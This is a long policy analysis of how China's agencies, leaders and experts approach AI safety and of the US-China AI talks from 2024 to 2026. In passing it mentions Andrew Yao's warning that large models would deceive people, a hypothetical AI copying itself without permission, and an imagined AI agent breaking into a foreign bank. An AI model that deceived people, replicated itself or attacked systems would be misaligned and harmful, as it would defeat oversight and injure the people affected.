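The Foreign Ministry represents China in international AI talks and can negotiate general principles. According to Asia Society, the ministry lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the planners, the CAC, the industry ministry, the police or the PLA. It relies heavily on the expertise of think tanks, especially the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University.

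The ministry's role in policy has also shrunk. *The Life of the Party(-State)*, a 2026 study by the American research institute RAND, found that the ministry now mainly transmits decisions made at higher levels. The study drew partly on 13 interviews with former American officials and outside experts, so it describes the ministry largely as foreigners encounter it. RAND advises American officials to put more effort into summits and into the Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission.

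A diplomat's signature can still commit China if the leadership has approved the text. But Chinese diplomats cannot offer concessions on behalf of other agencies on their own authority. They could agree that humans should control AI, for example, but offering to share the CAC's test results or open a PLA laboratory would require the consent of the body concerned or an order from someone above it.

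The Commerce Ministry has more to bargain with because it administers China's export controls, but it has little more freedom. Asia Society notes that higher-ranking bodies, such as the state planning commission, can step in on sensitive cases.

### CnAISDA, a network without a laboratory

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries have set up since 2023. It debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is a study of the association that the Carnegie Endowment published that June.

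A small group of well-connected experts built the association. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour; Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who advises the State Council; and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, announced the association in Paris, although its website does not mention her. Several of them have warned for years that advanced AI could threaten human survival. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, Yao said that humans would certainly be eliminated if they did nothing.

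Singer and colleagues believe that these experts are sincere, but they think the leadership backed the association mainly to gain a seat in international discussions. The association's name hints at the balance it had to strike, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

CnAISDA can speak for China at international meetings, bring Chinese experts together and advise the government, but it does not test models or regulate companies. When Singer and colleagues studied it, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, its listed address was at Tsinghua, and its website seemed to exist only in English. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and employed more than a hundred people. Fu Ying has said that the Chinese government supported the association's creation, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which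 part, and suggested it might be the state planners.

Some of its members, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, have tested AI systems for problems ranging from answers that harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of some of this work unclear. Another member, CCID, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little background in AI and may be there to represent industrial development.

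CnAISDA's obvious American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department agency that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. To compare test methods with CnAISDA, CAISI would have to work with one or more of the Chinese network's members, which answer to different parent bodies. One of the strongest candidates, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, since 2025. CAISI is an awkward partner for the Chinese too, because it publishes assessments of Chinese models that Beijing may regard as political.

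The network spared the Chinese government from choosing between several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that had wanted to become the country's official AI safety institute. Asia Society hopes that talks with Washington will now force that choice by pushing the government to give a few of the network's members the authority and resources to test frontier models.

### A test for biological weapons, step by step

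Suppose American officials propose that developers in both countries test every new frontier model, before release, for its ability to help someone make biological weapons. This resembles the exchange of testing practices that Bessent predicted in a November speech, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject for technical exchange, because neither government wants the ability to make such weapons to spread. But a commitment to test would go further than an exchange, because Beijing would have to impose a new duty on its companies.

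The proposal could stall at the first meeting if China sends a team like the one it sent to the 2024 talks in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that American participants complained privately that the Chinese team was mostly diplomats and generalists. Such a team could discuss the principle but not the test itself, and would have to take the proposal back to Beijing. Asia Society suggests watching whether Zeng Yi joins the Chinese delegation. His presence would be a sign that Beijing wanted a technical discussion, although he could not commit the government.

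The relevant agencies in Beijing would then give their views, and the security services would probably ask what American officials could learn from the tests. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations could become a way to spy on Chinese AI companies, and that any inspection of a model's inner workings would probably cross a red line. Beijing could therefore much more easily accept a promise that each country will test its own models than one that lets American testers examine Chinese ones. An exchange of results would fall in between, because detailed results would show what a model can do and perhaps which steps in making a weapon it makes easier.

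The planners and the industry ministry would consider how much testing delayed releases. They could easily accept a test that took a few days, but not one that held up every major release for a month. Open-weight models would cause the most disagreement. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model after its release, so testing beforehand matters more than it does for a chatbot that its owner can switch off. But the ministries responsible for growth would have good reason to defend open release.

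Someone would also have to write the test. China's AI Safety Governance Framework already names biological weapons as a risk, which would help the proposal's supporters, but a test needs specific questions, a definition of dangerous help and a pass mark. Its writers must know a lot about both AI and dangerous pathogens, and governments keep some knowledge about pathogens secret. The United States has a precedent in the nuclear field, where its nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories have tested models from the developer Anthropic for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Without similar links between Chinese testers and biosecurity experts, writing the test could be the slowest step even if a leader ordered the work to start, because the testers would lack the necessary experience.

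Enforcement would be easier because the CAC could add biological questions to its existing security assessments and refuse to register a model that failed. The PLA would also have less reason to object, since those assessments do not cover its own models.

If the agencies could not agree, different leaders could help depending on where the proposal had stalled. Cai Qi could press the CAC and take the security case to Xi. Ding Xuexiang could settle a dispute between planners and scientists, and Zhang Guoqing could get the industry ministry to agree. He Lifeng could make the commitment more attractive by winning a concession in return in the trade talks. None of the four could overrule the PLA, which has its own channel for assessing new commercial technology and so could take an objection to Xi without going through them. If Washington wanted the commitment to cover military models, Xi would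 have to decide.

### Could Xi simply order it?

The best argument against Asia Society's account is that Xi could remove most of these obstacles if he wanted to. He divided responsibilities among his deputies, and he could put one of them in charge of AI safety at any time. The behaviour of Chinese officials supports this view. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping Has Made His Government Afraid to Govern*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from November 2026, reports that before the Shenzhen summit American officials found no one at the working level willing to make commitments, even on routine matters, without Xi's explicit instructions. If officials are waiting for his instructions, they should act quickly once he gives them.

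Chinese agencies have also shown they can do detailed work on AI with another government. In November 2026 China and Singapore held the third round of their digital policy talks, co-chaired by the head of China's National Data Administration. The Straits Times reported that they completed a joint comparison of their AI rules and a draft guide to data protection for businesses. Ding Xuexiang co-chairs the annual council that oversees the wider relationship. A named agency therefore did the work, and a senior leader had a stake in the results. But Singapore is not a rival, and the work mainly helped companies follow the rules, without requiring either side to reveal a weakness.

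Asia Society argues that a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". A channel lets officials talk, but a process requires people in both governments who can agree on thresholds for danger, run tests, report the results and revise the method when the technology changes. Asia Society's main example is the Geneva talks, which had political backing but did not continue after the first meeting. It blames the choice of generalists to run them. Geopolitechs points to other causes, including the new Trump administration's lack of enthusiasm and the different complaints each side brought to Geneva. The talks are weak evidence for Asia Society's argument because they are a single case with several possible explanations.

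VOA found no written statement that included the Shenzhen understanding on military AI. Unless Xi has issued instructions in private, no Chinese agency has a text to carry out.

Getting honest information is a harder problem for Xi. In early 2024 Yi Huiman, then China's chief securities regulator, told him that share prices were falling because the economy was weak, according to people the Journal interviewed. Yi lost his job soon afterwards, and prosecutors later charged him with taking bribes. Government advisers and former officials said that some officials now hide bad news from Xi or invent good news. These sources are anonymous and the bribery charges may be justified, so the case does not prove that Yi lost his job for being candid. But other officials may still conclude that he did, and safety testing depends on people who report bad news. A tester who found that one of China's leading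 models could help make a pathogen would have to tell superiors who had promised Xi rapid progress.

The investigation of Chen Jining may add to this caution. Chen, the Party secretary of Shanghai, had helped develop the talent behind several AI start-ups before the Party placed him under investigation in November. Trivium China's *Turmoil at the Top* found no evidence that his closeness to business led to the investigation, but it predicts that other officials will become more wary of business leaders, especially foreign ones. Testing AI models before release would require officials to work closely with companies and, under an agreement with Washington, with foreigners too.

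Xi could therefore get an agreement signed far more easily than he could make it work. He could have the Cyberspace Administration of China blocking untested models within weeks. Building a testing body that told him the truth about China's best models would take longer, and he would have to protect the people who told it.

### Where the gap matters most

China's lack of a testing agency, and part of what Asia Society describes as a shortage of capacity, may also reflect what the leadership wants. Britain announced its institute in November 2023, and Chinese experts spent much of 2024 debating whether and how to build their own. Beijing eventually supported a network that put no new duties on developers, a design that Singer and colleagues link to Beijing's wish to keep developers competitive. If the leaders had wanted a powerful evaluator, they could have started building one then.

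The gap matters most for shared testing and the incident channel, because officials would have to recognise a dangerous model or a serious accident and have permission to tell the other side. It mattered less when Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, which required no model testers. A cap on the computing power used to train models would depend more on officials who know about chips and data centres, and China has plenty of them. The main obstacle to a cap would be Beijing's unwillingness to slow down.

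Washington has a similar problem. CAISI has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but developers work with it voluntarily and it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head four days after he started, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. Treasury Secretary Bessent manages the talks with China, but his department has a small staff for the job and little experience with AI. If Beijing created an agency with the power to hold back dangerous models, it would have no American counterpart with that power.

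## Statements by leaders and state-linked analysts

No Chinese leader appears to have said publicly whether he would accept a limit on how capable AI models become. Chinese leaders have said many times that people must keep control of AI, and that other countries must not use security as an excuse to hold China back. Optimists about an agreement tend to quote the remarks about control, while sceptics tend to quote the remarks about being held back, often from the same speech.

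### Xi in Shanghai

Xi opened the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026, his first in-person appearance there. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that his fullest remarks on AI had until then come from Politburo study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries. This time the state published the full text, in English as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

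Xi covered four subjects: open innovation, security, respect for different cultures, and global governance. Under security, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end, he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this is the first known time Xi has spoken of losing control of AI specifically. Xi had given a similar warning in January, at a study session on future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw the more prominent placement of safety as a small but real change, because safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks on AI, if it came up at all.

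Right after his sentence on human control, Xi asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and any state that puts its own security first at the expense of others. In their Associated Press report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Ng and Chan (2026) describe this as a longstanding Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions. Xi did not make either point conditional on the other, but a Chinese official preparing for talks with Washington can now cite him both to support controlling AI and to object to chip controls.

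It is less clear what Xi wants people to control. Arcesati found no firm sign that the leadership worries about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. The day before the speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay whose idea of control seemed to include preserving human judgment. If the worry is that people will let machines think for them, a cap on the size of models would do little to address it.

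Only a few of Xi's promises are specific enough to check. China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system and set up centres for AI applications with six regional groups. All of these spread AI without restraining it. They also suggest that Xi was addressing developing countries, and the leaders of Kazakhstan and Cambodia were in the room. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, argued that policymakers in Washington were not the target audience for the speech's language on diversity, and George Chen of The Asia Group told the Associated Press that the speech presented China as a reliable partner for the developing world. A speech written for that audience is weak evidence of what Xi would concede to Trump.

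Xi said that China wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". He was asking for better control of AI development without slowing it down.

### The Standing Committee and the diplomats

Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, addressed the same conference a year earlier. MIRI quotes his call for a global framework with "broad consensus as soon as possible". Anyone who objects can hold up a framework that needs broad consensus, so the call committed China to very little.

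Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave a more pointed warning at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, saying that if "this reckless competition among countries" continued, the world would face a "gray rhino", a large danger in plain view that nobody deals with. He said China was ready to help write "robust rules" under the United Nations. Ding blamed the competition itself, whereas officials more often blame terrorists, hostile states or faulty technology. A government that believed this would have a reason to want a slower race. However, Ding did not say who should slow down or by how much, and "reckless competition" could refer to American chip controls as easily as to the training of ever larger models.

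Chinese diplomats have used stronger images. Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that the world must regulate the development of AI and keep it from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Before the May 2026 summit, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, proposed that the two countries "check brakes before setting off", according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Either phrase would fit an agreement on testing or emergency shutdown. Such an agreement could still let both countries develop AI as fast as they like, and a shutdown mechanism would limit development only if the two governments had agreed when to use it.

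### The answer to calls for a slowdown

Beijing had to respond to an actual proposal in September 2026, although it came from a company, not the American government. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI, which he wrote would require cooperation with China. He also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and that Washington should keep its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

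Reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about the essay two days later. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He called on all parties to promote open and inclusive development. In the quoted remarks, he did not say what China would do if American companies slowed down first.

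State newspapers went further. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. *China Daily* saw a "coordinated play" by Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk to preserve American dominance, and compared their plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before it announces the guest list. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes the *Global Times* arguing that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of loss of control everywhere. These editorials object mostly to China's exclusion rather than to the idea of slowing down, so a negotiator could try to address their objection by letting China help write the rules.

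Amodei's proposal was a poor test of Beijing's willingness to slow down because it combined a slowdown with a policy of keeping China behind. Chinese officials could reject that combination even if they were willing to slow down. Analysts would learn more from their response to an offer of equal restraint that also opened the chip controls to negotiation.

State Security Minister Chen Yixin's article on AI appeared the day after Amodei's essay and did not mention it. Business Standard found no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing. Chen warned that countries with an advantage in AI could invoke national security to impose technology controls, monopolise standards and build closed systems. This warning repeats Xi's July complaint at greater length. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes Chen calling AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution.

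Mint concluded that China sees the danger but will not slow down while it is behind. Part of the evidence comes from engineers at leading Chinese laboratories, some of whom consider the threat to human survival remote. They do not set policy, but officials may learn about the technology from people like them. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested this is because American laboratories are further ahead, so their staff "may see more dangerous things". If she is right, Chinese views could change as Chinese models improve. Lu thinks this change has already begun among officials, who treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged.

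US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that he was assuming China would not engage. Bessent spoke six days before Guo answered Amodei. Neither government is known to have asked the other about a pause.

### Conditions from state television

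Chinese state media have said more than ministers about what Beijing might want in return. Before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state broadcaster CCTV, warned that discussions of safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) traces this fear to Washington's past use of national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and writes that it could cite AI safety next.

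CCTV was more constructive in a post from about the start of September. The Center for American Progress reports that many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's conditions for the talks. CCTV asked the two governments to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and asked Washington to show that any rules would bind American companies, for instance by investigating Anthropic and subjecting it to outside audits. The Center also quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, which comes closer to a shared limit than anything Xi, Li or Ding has said.

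The Center thinks the United States already meets much of the demand about its own companies. State attorneys general had opened investigations of OpenAI, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, and the federal government had delayed some American releases while leaving Chinese models alone. The other condition is harder to meet, because whoever decides what counts as a "genuine" threat decides what the talks can cover, and Beijing could class any limit on model size as disguised competition. The Center accepts that there will always be ways to avoid agreeing on a definition.

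A broadcaster's post carries much less authority than a ministry text, so it is a convenient place to test possible terms. No official has to defend them if Washington rejects them or the leadership changes its mind.

### Proposals from the institutes

The most specific Chinese proposal on slowing AI development comes from Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which belongs to the Ministry of State Security. According to a second-hand summary of his September 2026 article, he argued for levels of response instead of fixed red lines. He also proposed that China and the United States agree on when developers should slow or halt the training of a model. Neither side would share model parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves.

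Liu's approach avoids a weakness of red lines. If the rule is that AI must never copy itself without permission, for example, governments could disagree about whether a partial success in a laboratory breaks it, and they would have no milder response if it did. With graded levels, a worrying test result could lead to closer monitoring and a worse one to a halt. The ban on sharing parameters fits Chinese experts' fear that joint evaluation would be used for espionage, but it also makes the scheme harder to verify, because each side would need other evidence that the other had stopped training.

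Other Chinese experts still favour red lines. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed several for AI and compared the task to Cold War cooperation to prevent nuclear war, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants explicit red lines for nuclear weapons, such as a ban on autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. This open disagreement suggests that China's leadership has not yet decided what form limits on AI should take.

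CICIR, an institute close to the security services, had argued for cooperation between the two countries before Liu's article appeared. In an essay published during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, it warned that loss of control over AI could set off nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, and that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead a response. Liu's article went on to discuss what the two countries might do together.

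Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, wrote in May that China would exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, but would not accept "being folded passively into" review systems that Washington had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models or scientific exchange. Concordia AI, which summarised both her essay and CICIR's, cautions that such views shape the domestic debate but are not government policy.

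### Four well-connected experts

Foreigners most often hear about Chinese concern over AI from Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, who all helped found CnAISDA, the Chinese network that speaks to foreign AI safety institutes.

Fu Ying was ambassador to Britain, Australia and the Philippines and chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature, according to the biographical note to her essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Because she no longer holds those offices, she can test how foreigners react to an idea without committing the Chinese government to it.

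Xue Lan is closer to current policy, since he advises the State Council and heads the Tsinghua institute whose expertise the Foreign Ministry relies on. At the end of July 2026, *People's Daily* published an interview with him about the risks of AI and China's responsibility for governing them, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* covers a discussion on Capitol Hill, organised by Senator Sanders, that Xue joined with Zeng Yi earlier that year. Xue said there that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

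Zeng Yi has gone furthest in warning about AI's dangers. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. At the Sanders event he said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. In February 2026 he discussed the same danger with a *People's Daily* commentator. China Daily ran excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the headline "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's. State media therefore let a prominent scientist argue for going slowly without endorsing his argument.

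Andrew Yao's warnings carry unusual scientific weight because he is China's only Turing Award winner. In June 2025 he said that large models would deceive people once they became intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks". Like Zeng, he can warn the leadership that the danger is real, but Washington cannot learn from him how the leadership will respond.

### MIRI's case for a willing partner

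MIRI's July 2026 memo collects many of these statements as evidence that the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures want to coordinate "on the problem of AI", and that China has signalled a willingness to engage since at least 2017. The selection includes statements by Xi, Li, Ding, Zhang Jun, the Foreign Ministry and the scientists, as well as the declaration that China and the United States signed at the 2023 AI summit in Britain. Its breadth makes it hard to maintain that Beijing ignores the dangers or refuses to discuss them. The statements span three years and two American administrations, and some date from before Chinese models were serious rivals to American ones.

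The Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that Chinese leaders are sincere. The Party's first interest is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that spread chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Center argues that the Party probably thinks it has its own companies under control, so it would fear an American laboratory that rushed out a dangerous model under pressure from investors. This argument explains well why Beijing would want to know what American companies are doing, and why it might welcome limits on them. By the same argument, Beijing would have less reason to accept limits on Chinese companies, except in exchange for limits on American ones.

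MIRI's evidence is weaker on the limits themselves. The most alarming statements it cites come from the people with the least authority. Zeng speaks of extinction and of a superintelligence that would see humans as humans see ants, while Xi speaks of monitoring systems and consensus. MIRI lists only one commitment by China to refrain from something specific, the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and China gave up little by accepting it. China could keep the other commitments without changing much of what it does.

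Beijing could make its statements more credible by requiring Chinese developers to publish safety test results, which it could do without US agreement. Thorbecke cites a Concordia AI finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published such results with any release in the past year, and Beijing could require all ten to do so. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but a duty to publish test results would place much greater demands on the companies than this research does.

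MIRI also left out passages that complicate its case. Its quotation from Xi's second point stops at "always under human control", just before he discusses overstretched national security. MIRI quotes the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative on preventing risks and on an international institution, but not on technological monopolies and one-sided sanctions. It cites an April 2025 article by Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua, to show the scholars' support for cooperation. But in May 2026, two months before the memo came out, she called a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommended narrow work on shared risks. In September she added, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026), that Beijing had not yet set out a clear public agenda for the talks. MIRI also makes a small error in dating the founding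 of CnAISDA to June 2025, four months after the launch that Singer and colleagues describe.

No statement in the memo accepts, on China's behalf, a limit on AI development. Among the officials, Zhang Jun came closest when he spoke of regulating development. Zeng signed in support of a pause, but as a scientist. MIRI's material supports the claim that Beijing is willing to talk, and perhaps to write general rules, but not the claim that it would stop training larger models.

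### How far words can bind

A leader's words have practical effects in the Chinese system, though sceptics can dismiss them as empty. Officials repeat them and can cite them to argue for a budget or a new rule. In November, Xinhua reported that Xi had repeated his July formula about human control to Trump in Shenzhen. American negotiators can quote it too. After the July speech, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected stricter testing of models before release, even though Xi had also reaffirmed his support for open source.

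*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes another way experts influence policy, borrowing Matt Sheehan's phrase "the world of ideas" for the scholars and company researchers who frame problems before officials act on them. The recent history of warnings about human survival supports this view. In 2023 Zeng Yi was warning foreign audiences that AI could end humanity. In mid-November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned its own readers that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers may treat the article as the journal's own view, not a change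 of policy. Chinese developers, meanwhile, talk openly about AI that improves itself, and one of them, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

However, Xi did not define "control", so the word binds officials only loosely. They are also bound by his complaint about overstretched security, which Chen Yixin had already taken up by September. A Chinese negotiator could more easily reconcile a limit with that complaint if the limit addressed a danger that Beijing itself had called genuine. Liu Chong's article leaves room for such a limit. Xi and the rest of the Standing Committee have not yet named any circumstance in which China would stop training a model.

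## The negotiating record, 2024 to 2026

Chinese and American officials discussed AI on at least six official occasions between May 2024 and November 2026. Over that time China agreed to hold a dialogue, to give notice of serious incidents and to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The public record contains no Chinese promise to limit AI development and no American request for one.

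### Geneva, May 2024

Scholars and former officials started talking before the governments did. In 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's security studies centre began an unofficial (Track 2) dialogue on AI and international security. Fu Ying led the Chinese group, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American one. They discussed which targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI. The governments later took up a related subject, nuclear weapons, though this does not prove that the dialogue gave them the idea.

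Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to begin official talks, and the first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

American accounts usually say that the two teams came with different aims. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. He also writes that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal, as it did in 2024. Under such a deal, Washington would ease its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese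 safety measures. Singer does not specify who proposed the 2024 deal or which measures China would have taken.

China's account was more positive. The Foreign Ministry called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive. It said both sides had explained their views of AI's risks and what they were doing about them, and that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. It also said China had stated its "solemn position" on American AI restrictions against China.

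Both accounts agree that China raised the restrictions, but they differ on whether the complaint was one item among several or the main reason the Chinese team came. Neither account records how much of the day it took up, and each government had an interest in its own version, since the Americans could blame Beijing for the limited results and Beijing could show its public that its diplomats had stood up to Washington. Even so, China's choice of a regional diplomat to lead its team suggests that it treated the meeting more as part of its relationship with the United States than as a technical consultation.

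When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments spoke of holding a second round of AI talks at an appropriate time, but they did not hold one while Biden was in office.

### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. Both governments included these points in their published accounts of the meeting.

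The first sentence is a narrow limit on use. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon but not the systems that inform that decision. An AI system could still sort satellite images, warn of an incoming attack or recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice. This would technically count as human control even if a president had only four minutes to decide and saw only one recommendation. The second sentence is broader but contains no requirement that an inspector could check, because every army considers its own conduct prudent.

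The Lima commitment is still the clearest case of China accepting any limit on AI in an exchange with the United States. China made it six months after the Geneva talks, although the United States had not relaxed the chip controls that China had complained about there. Beijing was therefore willing to treat at least one AI risk separately from its grievances over chips, when the promise required it to give up little.

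### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the leaders' agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the first day of the visit, Singer argued that the prospects were better than in 2024 because China had begun to invest more in AI safety. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, considered the results similar to his company's. Singer recommended starting with methods for testing models, such as how to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. He wanted both sides to withhold any specialist biological knowledge they feed into models and the prompts they use to extract sensitive information.

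The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) opens with the leaders' more general agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. AI came under this heading. Fudan University (2026) judged that the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The specialists DigiChina consulted after the visit were less sure, and its editors described the promise of the new consultation channels as uncertain.

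Beijing had other reasons to want a calmer relationship. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Xi probably emphasized strategic stability to extend the trade truce and gain time, because Beijing hoped to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue serves this aim by giving Washington a reason to keep meeting. Chinese concern about AI may still be sincere, but Beijing would have had reason to agree to a dialogue even if it expected to learn nothing about AI from it.

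### The September talks in New York

The two governments next discussed AI on 20 September 2026, when He Lifeng held trade talks in New York with Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily gave AI one sentence at the end of its account, after the trade issues.

Four days later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The discussion took place during the eighth round of those consultations, which also covered tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. It was the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, but the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva.

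China sent a far more senior official than it had sent to Geneva. But because he also handles trade, the AI dialogue may end if the trade truce collapses, even if neither country has changed its view of AI.

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent used the meeting to work on a channel for warnings about AI incidents. American officials announced the plan before the leaders met. The September agreement on giving notice of incidents was thus largely ready when Xi arrived in Washington, and the American side had pushed for it.

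### Washington, September 2026

At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that their countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good. He wanted AI development to stay under human control and serve people's well-being. Trump had said beforehand that AI would be a major topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. Xi, not Trump, asked for more joint work, though he did not propose a limit.

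*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, and for a day it looked as if nothing would be written down. The White House then released a fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own list of outcomes. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

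The table compares the AI commitments, using Berkowitz's report for the American text and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* for the Chinese one.

| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| What the talks cover | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
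| Warning line | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Word for the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" |

The American fact sheet records an agreement on terminology that the Chinese commitments do not reflect. Two months later in Shenzhen, Xi still used "AI", according to Xinhua. The simplest explanation is that Trump likes the new term and Beijing saw no reason to adopt it or dispute it.

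The two texts probably cover the same systems, but their different wording could still cause trouble in a dispute. Suppose a fairly simple AI agent broke into a foreign bank. An official who did not want to report it could cite the American text and argue that the agent was nowhere near super intelligence. A definition of "incident" would settle whether the break-in had to be reported, whichever name the governments used for the systems.

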